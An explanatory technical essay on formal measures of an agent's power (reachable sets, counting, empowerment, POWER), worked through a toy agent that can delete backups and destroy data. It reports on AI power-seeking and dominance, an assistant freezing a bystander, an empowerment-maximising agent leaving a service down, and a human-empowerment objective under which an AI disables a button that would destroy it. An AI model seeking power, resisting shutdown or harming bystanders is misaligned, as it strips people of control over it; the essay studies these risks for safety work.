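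The safest rule is that one position gives at least as much power as another if its set of options contains the other's. Whatever the system wants, it can do at least as well with the larger set. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) proves a version of this for strategy-proof mechanisms, rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome and never reward a false report. A person's "menu" is the set of outcomes they could get by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same. If any outcome might be the person's favourite, one mechanism always serves them at least as well as a second exactly when its menus always contain the second mechanism's menus.

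With no time limit, the guaranteed reachable set for state *x* contains the set for state *y* exactly when the system in *x* can guarantee getting to *y*, because once in *y* it can go on to anything it could guarantee from there. The data agent in C (down, backup exists) can guarantee every state, so C ranks above the other three. A ranks above B, since the agent can delete the backup. D cannot be ranked against A or B, because the agent can neither force the data loss from those states nor undo it.

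The agent has the most power during an outage (C), because it can then restore the service, leave it down or destroy the data, whereas in A it cannot guarantee either an outage or data loss.

Inclusion can rank only a few pairs of positions. For two random subsets of a set of 20 states, one contains the other only about 0.6% of the time. Reachable sets are not random, but most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither set contains the other.

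*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares whole futures by recording how much discounted time the system spends in each state taking each action. State *x* is at least as powerful as *x′* if every such record available from *x′* is also available from *x*. This is equivalent to doing at least as well from *x* as from *x′* on every possible goal. Taken literally, this definition never ranks two different states of one model, because some goal rewards only being in *x′*, and a system that is already there always scores higher on it. The comparison is still useful for one state under two sets of rules, such as A with and without permission to delete.

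Oberman also points out that any measure that never falls when options are added must agree with inclusion wherever inclusion ranks two positions. Such measures of power can therefore conflict only over pairs that inclusion leaves unranked.

### Counting

Counting the states in each position's set lets us compare any two positions. The data agent's guaranteed sets have 2 states at A, 1 at B, 4 at C and 1 at D, so C ranks first, A second, and B and D tie for last.

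Pattanaik and Xu (1990) show that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to counting, a principle they nevertheless call naive:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more.

The sets {*a*} and {*c*} tie, so adding *b* to both shows that {*a*, *b*} ties with {*b*, *c*}. Similarly, {*b*} ties with {*d*}, so adding *c* to both shows that {*b*, *c*} ties with {*c*, *d*}. All pairs therefore tie, and the same argument extends to larger sets. The axiom that all single-option sets tie is the hardest to accept here, because it ranks a running service without a backup equal to a total loss of the data.

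A count also depends on how finely the modeller describes the states. Suppose we split D into ten states according to which of ten error messages the dead service displays, and the agent can change the message whenever it likes:

| State | Guaranteed reachable set | Size | Size after splitting D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: running, backup exists | A, B | 2 | 2 |
| **B**: running, no backup | B | 1 | 1 |
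| **C**: down, backup exists | A, B, C, D | 4 | 13 |
| **D**: data lost for good | D | 1 | 10 |

After the split, an agent that has lost all the data seems five times as powerful as one with a running service and a backup. The ranking by inclusion does not change.

Pattanaik and Xu noticed this problem themselves. If someone can already have a blue car, offering them a red one counts as a full extra option. Basteck and Lojkine partly solve the problem by treating two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference they might hold. The ten error messages then count as one outcome if nobody could care which one appears, but the measure now depends on what people might want.

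*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) finds that counting gives the complete ranking closest to inclusion under one measure of distance between rankings, but not under another. It warns against reading this result as a case for counting.

AI researchers have used counts anyway. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) train an assistant to help another agent, without knowing that agent's goal, by giving it more choice. Their simplest measure of choice is the number of states the other agent might be in after a fixed number of steps, given how it behaves. They note that this measure ignores how likely each state is and is impractical when there are very many states. Like the possible reachable set, it also counts states the agent reaches only by luck, so it might not fall when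 the data agent loses the backup.

### Volume

When the states are continuous, volume replaces the count of reachable states. In a linear system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the state and inputs. The states such a system can reach from rest with one unit of input energy form an ellipsoid. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) explains that the determinant of a matrix called the controllability Gramian measures the volume of this ellipsoid. *Twofold Control* (2026) extends the measure to systems whose designer also chooses the starting state.

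Reachable sets with the same volume can differ greatly. An ellipse that extends 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in the other has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but reaching a point one unit away takes about 50 times as much energy on average. If a system cannot influence one of its hundred variables at all, the volume is zero, the same as if it could influence none. We can measure the volume over the other 99 variables, but the result can't be compared with a volume over all hundred.

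The choice of scale matters for the same reason as the splitting of states. Suppose one agent can set the free space on a disk anywhere from 1 to 10 gigabytes, and another can set it anywhere from 100 to 200. In gigabytes, the second agent's range is about eleven times as long as the first's. On a logarithmic scale, the first agent's range is more than three times as long as the second's, because it covers a factor of ten rather than two.

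### Bringing goals back in

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, criticizes the "severe incompleteness" of ranking sets of options by inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of ranking them by counting, and shows how information about preferences can help with both. If we know exactly what someone wants, a set is worth as much as its best member. If the person might have any of several preferences, one set offers at least as much freedom as another when its best member is at least as good under each of them. This rule ranks every pair of sets when only one preference is possible. It ranks fewer pairs as we allow more preferences, and it is the same as inclusion once we allow all of them.

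Ruling out a few goals completes the ranking for the data agent. If every goal under consideration puts D last, then A and B rank above D, and the full order is C, A, B, D. This assumption is reasonable when the company is judging its own options, but it is a bad one for judging a threat because it excludes the agents that would want to destroy the data.

A further method gives each possible preference a probability and averages the value of the best option across preferences. Foster describes this method, which comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, and notes that it can reduce to counting again when all preference orderings are equally likely. Another option is to weight the states directly. Giving each of the ten error messages a tenth of D's weight cancels the effect of the split, but someone still has to decide that the messages are trivial variants of one outcome.

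### What an agent with unknown goals would choose

Tarsney tests measures of power by whether they predict behaviour. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and each path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and a position's options are all the lotteries available from it. The agent may randomise between strategies, so any mixture of two available lotteries is also available.

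Agents maximise expected utility, but we do not know their goals. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing utilities between 0 and 1 from a probability distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. A measure of power is *weakly convergent* if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the position with more power, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

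Tarsney defines four ways in which position *i* can give more power than position *j*:

| Relation | Position *i* gives more power than *j* if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| **Inclusion** | *i* has every lottery that *j* has, and others | Strict |
| **Interiority** | All of *j*'s lotteries lie inside *i*'s set, away from its boundary | Absolute |
| **Permuted inclusion** | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
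| **Permuted interiority** | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

The proof for inclusion starts from a lottery that is available in *i* but not in *j*. Under some utility function, this lottery is better than everything available in *j*. The same is true under all sufficiently similar utility functions, which together have positive probability. Every other agent can do at least as well in *i* as in *j*, so *i* is the likelier choice. Interiority gives a stronger result because, from any lottery in the interior of *i*'s set, an agent can shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that is not indifferent among all outcomes therefore strictly prefers *i*.

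Relabelling allows comparisons between sets that contain different outcomes, but the predictions are weaker. Suppose *j* offers only a lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, while *i* offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns *j*'s lottery into one of *i*'s, so *i* gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent chooses *j* if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and *i* if its preference is reversed. These preferences are equally likely, so *i*'s extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to choose *i*.

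Another philosopher, Gallow, has objected that results like these follow too easily from how one defines power. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents may give things up or take risks to gain power, and that they cover more specific aims such as survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, so survival gives more power by inclusion if a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. The data example does not meet this condition. D leaves the agent with one lottery, a certain loss of the data, but no policy from A can make that loss certain by a fixed date, so A does not give more power than D by inclusion.

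Comparing positions by their lotteries also leaves more pairs unranked than comparing them by their guaranteed sets. Over two steps, an agent that waits in B destroys the data with probability 0.19, while no policy starting from A destroys it with probability above 0.1. The agent can avoid any risk of losing the data over those two steps if it starts from A, but not if it starts from B. So comparing lotteries does not rank A and B, although A's guaranteed set contains B's.

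### Why no complete ranking works

We might hope to fill the gaps with a better measure. Tarsney proves that this is impossible if the measure has to predict what agents choose under every distribution that meets the three conditions. The proof compares two positions, which we can call "remove" and "boost". With four outcomes:

- In "remove", the agent eliminates one outcome, and the other three each have probability 1/3.
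- In "boost", the agent raises one outcome to probability 1/2, and the other three each have probability 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. Their best expected utilities are:

| Agent | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Hard to please** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

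The easy-to-please agent chooses "remove" to get rid of the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent chooses "boost" to favour the one good outcome. A distribution can meet all three conditions even if nearly all its agents are almost exactly easy to please, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one. Nearly every agent drawn from it then chooses "remove". In a similar distribution of hard-to-please agents, nearly every agent chooses "boost".

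A complete ranking must put "remove" first, put "boost" first or rank them equally. Each of these rankings conflicts with one of the two distributions, including the tie, which would require both choices to be equally likely. So no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

One complete measure that Tarsney considers averages the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes. For four outcomes, "remove" and "boost" tie exactly at about 0.646, although one kind of agent always chooses "remove" and the other always chooses "boost". A measure can both rank every pair and predict behaviour if we assume more about the agent's goals, but its predictions are then only as good as that assumption.

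### Near-absolute power

The problem does not arise with absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can also produce every possible lottery over outcomes, so its set contains every other set. The data agent has this power in C, where it can choose with certainty which of the four states it will be in two steps later. This power is absolute only over the differences that the four states record.

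Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change. Suppose an agent can give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. A hard-to-please agent gets an expected utility of 0.97, far more than the 1/2 it gets from "boost". An easy-to-please agent gets 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it gets from "remove".

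The easy-to-please agent would therefore still choose "remove", but only by a margin of 0.01. Near-absolute power limits how much any agent can lose by choosing it, though it doesn't restore a perfect ranking. Agents will therefore usually want such power unless they already have good prospects or seizing it has serious drawbacks. Tarsney concludes that these arguments are more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI system with a real chance of dominating everyone else than that of one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

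### What people can still guarantee

An agent can be powerful without having power over anyone else. Basteck and Lojkine distinguish freedom from power over others by whose outcomes an agent's choices affect. In their example, three people choose objects in turn from *a*, *b* and *c*, and the second and third both like *a* best and *c* least. The first person can take any object, so their freedom has size 3. The second person gets *b* if the first takes *a*, and gets *a* otherwise, so the first person's power over the second has size 2. This is true even if the first person cares only about their own object.

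For AI safety, we also need to know what people can do if the AI system works against them. To find out, we exchange the roles in the earlier calculations, so that people choose the policy and the AI system's actions become the disturbance. Oberman defines human power this way. For each goal *u*, it is the best score a person can guarantee whatever the AI does:

*W*<sub>*u*</sub> = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>σ</sub> *V*<sub>*u*</sub>(π, σ)

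Here π is the person's policy, σ is the AI's policy, and *V*<sub>*u*</sub> is the resulting score. Oberman applies this to an AI that can only give advice. In the smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and the AI can recommend the easy one. Someone who follows advice 30% of the time can guarantee an average of only 0.7 per round. This holds even if the AI always gives good advice, because the definition depends on what the AI could do. Oberman takes the idea from republican political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill, even if that person is kind.

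In the data example, suppose that a maintenance crew decides at each step whether a fault occurs, and the agent may do anything:

| State | Agent can guarantee reaching | Crew can guarantee reaching | Can the crew keep the data safe for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: running, backup exists | A, B | A | Yes |
| **B**: running, no backup | B | B, D | Yes |
| **C**: down, backup exists | A, B, C, D | C | No |
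| **D**: data lost for good | D | D | No |

From A and B, the crew keeps the data safe by preventing every fault. The agent can then only switch between having a backup and not having one. From C, the agent can delete the last copy, and nothing the crew does about faults can stop it. The robust viability kernel of "the data exist" is therefore {A, B} for the crew, whereas it was {A, C} when the agent was protecting the data against faults.

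Counting states would be misleading here too. The crew can reach the most states in B, because there it can cause a fault and destroy the data. The company cares that the crew can keep the data, and a list of reachable states does not show this. Reducing the agent's power also does not always give people more. In D, neither the agent nor the crew can do anything, so under a rule that only kept the agent's power low, losing the data would count as a success.

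Real crews cannot prevent every fault, so they cannot guarantee that the data will survive for ever. But if maintenance cuts the fault rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per step, the probability that the data survive ten steps starting from A, against an agent doing its best to destroy them, rises from 0.39 to 0.91. Removing the agent's permission to delete would let a crew that can prevent all faults keep the data safe starting from C as well.

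Assuming the worst behaviour also leaves out help that people can reasonably expect. In C, the crew cannot restore the service by itself, so the calculation counts the service as outside the crew's power even if the agent has restored it every time so far. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead measures human power with a model of how people behave and what they expect from the AI. This is a better guide to what people can achieve while the AI cooperates, but the worst-case calculation is still needed to tell whether they could manage without its cooperation.

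## Measuring control by information: empowerment

Empowerment accounts for how likely the agent is to reach each state, which a count of reachable states does not. It treats the agent's actions as a message sent and a later state as the message received. The more an observer could learn about the actions from the later state alone, the more influence the agent has over that state.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that would account for the value of sugar to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person, since each gives its owner more options.

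### From entropy to empowerment

The calculation starts with *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a random quantity *Y* takes each value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its entropy is

*H*(*Y*) = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from four equally likely options has 2 bits, and an outcome known in advance has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

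*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The last term is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. Suppose the data agent is in state A (running, backup exists) and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to wait or delete the backup. The next state is A with probability 0.45, B (running, no backup) with probability 0.5, and C (down, backup exists) with probability 0.05. The entropy of the next state is about 1.23 bits. If we know that the agent waited, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain because a fault may have occurred, and if we know that it deleted the backup, none remains. The average is about 0.23 bits, so the mutual information is about 1.23 − 0.23 = 1 bit.

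An agent that always waits conveys nothing, although it could have done something else. To measure what the agent could do, empowerment takes the maximum over every way of choosing the actions:

*E*<sub>*n*</sub>(*s*) = max *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *X* is a sequence of *n* actions starting in state *s*, and *Y* is the state after the last of them. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity. For the data agent, one step ahead gives:

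| Present state | Empowerment | Possible next states | Next states the agent can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: running, backup exists | 1 bit | A, B, C | B |
| **B**: running, no backup | 0.9 bits | A, B, D | None |
| **C**: down, backup exists | 1.585 bits | A, C, D | A, C, D |
| **D**: data lost for good | 0 bits | D | D |

In A, the next state always shows whether the agent deleted the backup, which is one bit of information. In B, a fault hides the agent's choice one time in ten. In C, the three actions lead to three different states, which gives log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.585, bits.

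The score is highest while the service is down. An agent trained to stay in states with high one-step empowerment would wait in A until a fault caused an outage, then leave the service down, because restoring it would cut the score from 1.585 bits to 1. Looking two steps ahead does not help, since the scores become 1.01, 0.91, 2 and 0, in the same order. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, warn more generally that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a state its designers want unless that state is highly empowered.

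### Where empowerment and reachability part

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one final state. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about that state, so the mutual information equals the state's entropy. The entropy is largest when the agent makes all reachable states equally likely, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

The possible and guaranteed reachable sets are also identical in such a world, so empowerment is just the logarithm of a count. Like any count, it gives trivial differences between outcomes the same weight as important ones. If an agent that had destroyed the data could still choose which of ten error messages to display, D would score 3.32 bits, more than three times as much as A.

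A guaranteed reachable set excludes any state that a disturbance, however rare, could keep the agent from reaching, whereas empowerment averages over disturbances. In B, the agent controls nothing under the definition from Cartesian frames, but its empowerment is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of a fault. A one-in-a-billion chance of a fault barely reduces its empowerment.

The same holds for Garrabrant's meteor, an event with probability *p* that leads to one otherwise unreachable state whatever the agent does. It multiplies empowerment by 1 − *p* instead of removing all control. But because empowerment is an average, it can't serve as a guarantee. An agent with a score of 0.9 bits could lose a minute or the whole database when things go wrong.

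### Calculating it under noise

When actions have uncertain results, the maximum usually has no simple formula. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves the probabilities of the actions in rounds:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each final state is under this mixture of sequences.
3. For each sequence, calculate how far its own results differ from the mixture: *d* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*)].
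4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2<sup>*d*</sup>, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of *d* stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

The algorithm assigns more probability to actions with distinctive results. In B, waiting and deleting have the same effect, so starting with equal probabilities gives a first estimate of 0.826 bits, which is below the capacity. One round raises the probability of saving from 0.33 to 0.48 and the estimate to 0.899 bits. Further rounds bring the probability to 0.5 and the estimate to 0.9 bits.

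The number of sequences is the main obstacle. Three actions over ten steps already give 59,049 sequences, and large systems need approximations.

Fixing the sequence in advance also misrepresents an agent that can observe before it acts. Starting from A, the sequence "wait, then delete the backup" destroys the data if a fault occurs during the first step. An agent that checked for a fault before deleting the backup could restore the service instead. *Closed-loop* empowerment allows later actions to depend on what the agent has observed. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most calculations still fixed the sequence in advance, although feedback can raise the score.

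### Influence the agent cannot perceive

In the original definition, the message arrives at the agent's own sensors, so influence the agent cannot perceive does not count. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of the firing, the patient's empowerment does not include this ability.

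Counting only the effects an agent can sense suits a theory of how animals adapt, but it is dangerous when judging a threat. Suppose the data agent can observe only whether the service is running. From A, the service is certain to be running at the next step if the agent deletes the backup, and has a 0.9 probability of running if it waits, so the two actions usually lead to the same observation. The agent's one-step empowerment in A falls from 1 bit to about 0.05, although the deletion is as harmful as before. An analyst should therefore measure an AI system's influence on whatever people care about, whether or not the system can sense it.

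### Horizons and paths

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and ignores how much an agent discounts the future. In one of their counterexamples, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. This happens with a machine that moves left or right from a central position and must return to the centre on the next step. After an odd number of steps it can be in either of two places, which gives 1 bit, but after an even number it can only be in the centre, which gives 0 bits.

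They also show that two positions can have the same empowerment at every horizon even though one gives more control. Suppose an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and stops in one of two final states. In the first world, each intermediate state leads to only one of the final states. In the second, each leads to both. In either world, the agent has two possible locations after one step and two after two steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But the agent can choose the intermediate and final states independently only in the second world, which matters if its goals depend on both states.

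One possible fix is to measure how much information the actions carry about the whole path, not just its last state. Under this measure, the first world has two possible paths and scores 1 bit, while the second has four and scores 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues had already mentioned that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the final one.

Measuring paths alone leaves the horizon problem unsolved, because the score of the machine that moves left and right would grow by one bit every two steps. Turner and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A finite model has only finitely many of these, so the score rises towards a limit. The machine's score is then 1 bit at every horizon. They still think their own measure, POWER, which averages over goals, is better suited to Markov decision processes.

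*The Geometry of Empowerment* replaces the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, and the discount rate determines how long the horizon usually is. It proves that in finite models, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a reward the agent learns about later, provided that the possible rewards favor no particular direction. This guarantee fails in continuous models, where a state with unlimited empowerment may offer almost no ability to adapt. For example, an agent that can set a dial to a million distinguishable positions has about 20 bits of empowerment, even if every position earns nearly the same reward.

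### Combining empowerment with a viability kernel

Tsiokos studies an artificial world in which an agent moves left or right around a ring. Noise can damage the agent, and its moves and repairs draw on a limited budget. For states in the robust viability kernel, Tsiokos measures the agent's empowerment over its position on the ring, counting only action sequences that the starting budget covers.

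Two tests check that the method does not find control where there is none. A system with a single available action scores 0 bits over one, two and three steps, even though its state keeps changing. In the other test, an external schedule determines what happens next and the system's actions have no effect. Modeling the schedule as part of the environment gives a score of 0 bits, but mistakenly modeling it as the system's action gives 1 bit. An analyst could make the same mistake by crediting an AI agent with restarts that a timer triggers.

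Empowerment can also change while the size of the kernel stays the same. In one of two versions of the ring, the order of moves matters because the effect of a move depends on when the agent makes it. Both versions have a kernel of 64 states and a median one-step empowerment of 1.05 bits. Median two-step empowerment is 1.66 bits in the version where order matters and 1.12 bits in the other. When Tsiokos removes the ability to repair damage, the kernel is empty, and empowerment counts as 0 by convention.

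Median empowerment over two steps rises with the agent's skill, from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits across three levels. This is weak evidence about real agents. Greater skill in the model only means that moves go wrong less often, and a less noisy channel should carry more information, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation works as expected. Tsiokos also supplies the list of actions and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, both of which are hard to identify in a real system.

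We learn more about the data agent from the combination if we allow only actions that stay inside the kernel. With the kernel for "the data exist", the agent can't delete the backup in A or C. In C, its empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1 bit, which is the choice between restoring the service and leaving it down. In A, the company's normal state, waiting and saving have the same results, so its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. All of the agent's influence there comes from its ability to delete the backup.

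### Assistants that empower people

An AI system's own empowerment is a reason for concern, but some researchers train assistants to increase a person's empowerment because such an assistant can help without having to work out what the person wants.

However, it may choose an interface with many irrelevant effects. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which they score two interfaces over three steps, using the closed-loop version that measures whole paths. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person attain at most one of four goals, at any of the three steps, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

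Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider the information that a path carries about which goal the person is pursuing. Rewarding the assistant for increasing this information does not necessarily help the person, because it measures whether outcomes differ with the person's goal, not whether the person achieves it. Suppose an interface serves two goals, delivering the intended one 90% of the time and neither the rest of the time. The path then carries 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone rewires the interface so that each goal's commands deliver the other goal, the path still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want.

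Help that is useful to one person may harm someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user in five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander each moved towards goals, and walls and movable boxes could block them. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of possible assistant abilities.

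They trained assistants in two ways, either to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They used *effective* empowerment, which is the information that a given way of acting actually conveys and not the maximum it could. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its score was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The percentages of layouts in which this happened were:

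| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Push boxes next to it** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push or pull boxes next to it** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box from anywhere** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps** | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training gave similar results for the weaker assistants but very different ones for the stronger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to intervene.

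As with relative reachability, what counts as harm depends on the baseline, which here is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box alone because moving it would not benefit the user. A random assistant might free the bystander by accident, so the trained one appears to disempower the bystander. It would not appear to do so if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing. The harm is clearer in other layouts, such as when the assistant moves onto the bystander's goal and stays there for the rest of the run.

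A simple remedy is to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. An assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum can also increase when one person loses all their empowerment, if the other gains enough.

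### A fair objective

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which dates from August 2026, replaces information with the ability to attain goals. A goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by entering that set. For each goal *g* that the person might have, *C*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*) is the probability that they would attain it from state *s* if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

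*I*(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*)<sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. The paper recommends ζ = 2. Someone who can attain any one of *k* goals with certainty has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of power.

Each *C*<sub>*g*</sub> is close to the probability used earlier to define a capture basin at a given level, which is the probability of reaching a target. Unlike that probability, *C*<sub>*g*</sub> is discounted and depends on a prediction of how the person and the AI system will act, rather than on the best possible policy. The measure covers reaching any condition a person might want, but not keeping it true, because the person gets full credit on first entering the set. It can include a goal such as "the service never goes down" only if the states also record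 history.

The score also depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose a person is in the data agent's position and delay is not discounted. If the goals are the four single states, the person has 2 bits of power in A, since all four are reachable with probability 1, and 0 bits in D. If every non-empty set of states is a goal, the person has 3.91 bits in A and 3 bits in D. Eight of the fifteen sets contain D, so the score in D counts eight goals that are already met, even though the person can't change anything there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this in their version by excluding goals that hold at the start.

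The score still favours an outage when it is based on goals. With single states as goals, ζ = 2 and a discount of 0.9 per step, C scores 1.71 bits and A scores 1.15, because in A the person has to wait for a fault before reaching C or D. The paper proves that the score is at least as high as empowerment for a single choice when each outcome is a goal, ζ = 1 and the person makes no mistakes. The two are very close in the data example. In B, for instance, the one-step score is 0.93 bits and one-step empowerment is 0.9 bits.

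The proposal differs more from earlier ones in how it combines the power of different people. It scores a group as −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−ξ*I*<sub>*h*</sub></sup>, where *I*<sub>*h*</sub> is the power of person *h* and ξ sets how strongly the objective protects those with the least power. If four people each start at 1 bit and ξ = 2, no gain for three of them can make up for the fourth dropping to 0. An assistant with this objective would therefore have a strong reason not to freeze a bystander.

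The paper derives several kinds of behaviour from small mathematical models and does not test a working system. An AI system with this objective would limit the number of options it offered to people who make mistakes, whereas one that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount is 0.99 per step, the system would ask for confirmation once before obeying.

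The system would also usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because the measure counts the system's help as part of people's power and destroying the system would end that help permanently. A system given an objective meant to preserve people's power could therefore remove their only permanent way of stopping it.

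## Measuring control by achievable goals: attainable utility

Empowerment gives a system credit for every outcome it can influence, whether or not the outcome is any use to it. Attainable utility starts from a goal instead. The goal is a reward *R*(*s*) for each state, and the attainable utility of a state is the best discounted total that any policy can expect to collect from there:

*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>π</sub> E[*R*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + γ*R*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + γ²*R*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …], with *s*<sub>0</sub> = *s*

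Suppose the data agent gets 1 point for each step in state A (running, backup exists) and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Its attainable utility is 9.17 in A, 7.43 in B (running, no backup), 8.26 in C (down, backup exists) and 0 in D (data lost). If it gets points only in D, its attainable utility is 4.26 in A, 4.74 in B, 9 in C and 10 in D. Attainable utility for one goal measures how well a state suits that goal, so a measure of power has to combine many goals.

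### The formula for POWER

Turner and colleagues draw the rewards at random from a probability distribution and average the results:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E<sub>*R*</sub>[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying their total by (1 − γ)/γ gives an average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

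In a small example, each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average draw. In another state, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, so it can choose the better of two draws, which averages 2/3.

A state has less POWER if the agent can only visit its neighbour than if it can also stay there. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step. POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon whether the agent can stay in the neighbour or only visit it.

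An agent that can move immediately to any of *n* states and stay there has POWER *n*/(*n* + 1). Each additional state therefore adds less POWER than the one before.

### The data agent's POWER

When γ is close to 1, only the long-run average reward matters. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the rewards in the four states, again independent and uniform.

- **From D**, the agent gets *d* forever, so its POWER is 0.5.
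- **From A or C**, it can restore the service after every fault, which means ten steps in A for each step in C on average and a reward of (10*a* + *c*)/11 per step. It can also leave the service down and get *c*, or destroy the data and get *d*. It cannot stay in B forever, because a fault will eventually destroy the data, so *b* does not matter. POWER is the mean of the largest of the three rewards. If *m* is the larger of the first two, the mean of the larger of *m* and *d* is (1 + *m*²)/2. The mean of *m*² is about 0.478, so POWER is about 0.739.
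- **From B**, saving is at least as good as waiting for every goal, because an agent that gets back to A can still destroy the data later. Saving works nine times in ten, so POWER is 0.9 × 0.739 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.715.

Deleting the backup in A therefore costs the agent about 0.024, and losing the data costs it about 0.239.

This calculation weights faults by their probability rather than using the worst case. If the fault rate is *p*, deleting the backup reduces POWER by *p* times the difference in POWER between A and D. As with relative reachability, this reduction is close to zero when faults are very rare. The model also represents other people's reactions as fixed probabilities, so it leaves out opponents who adapt to the agent. POWER is therefore a reasonable summary of what an agent can expect to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee any outcome.

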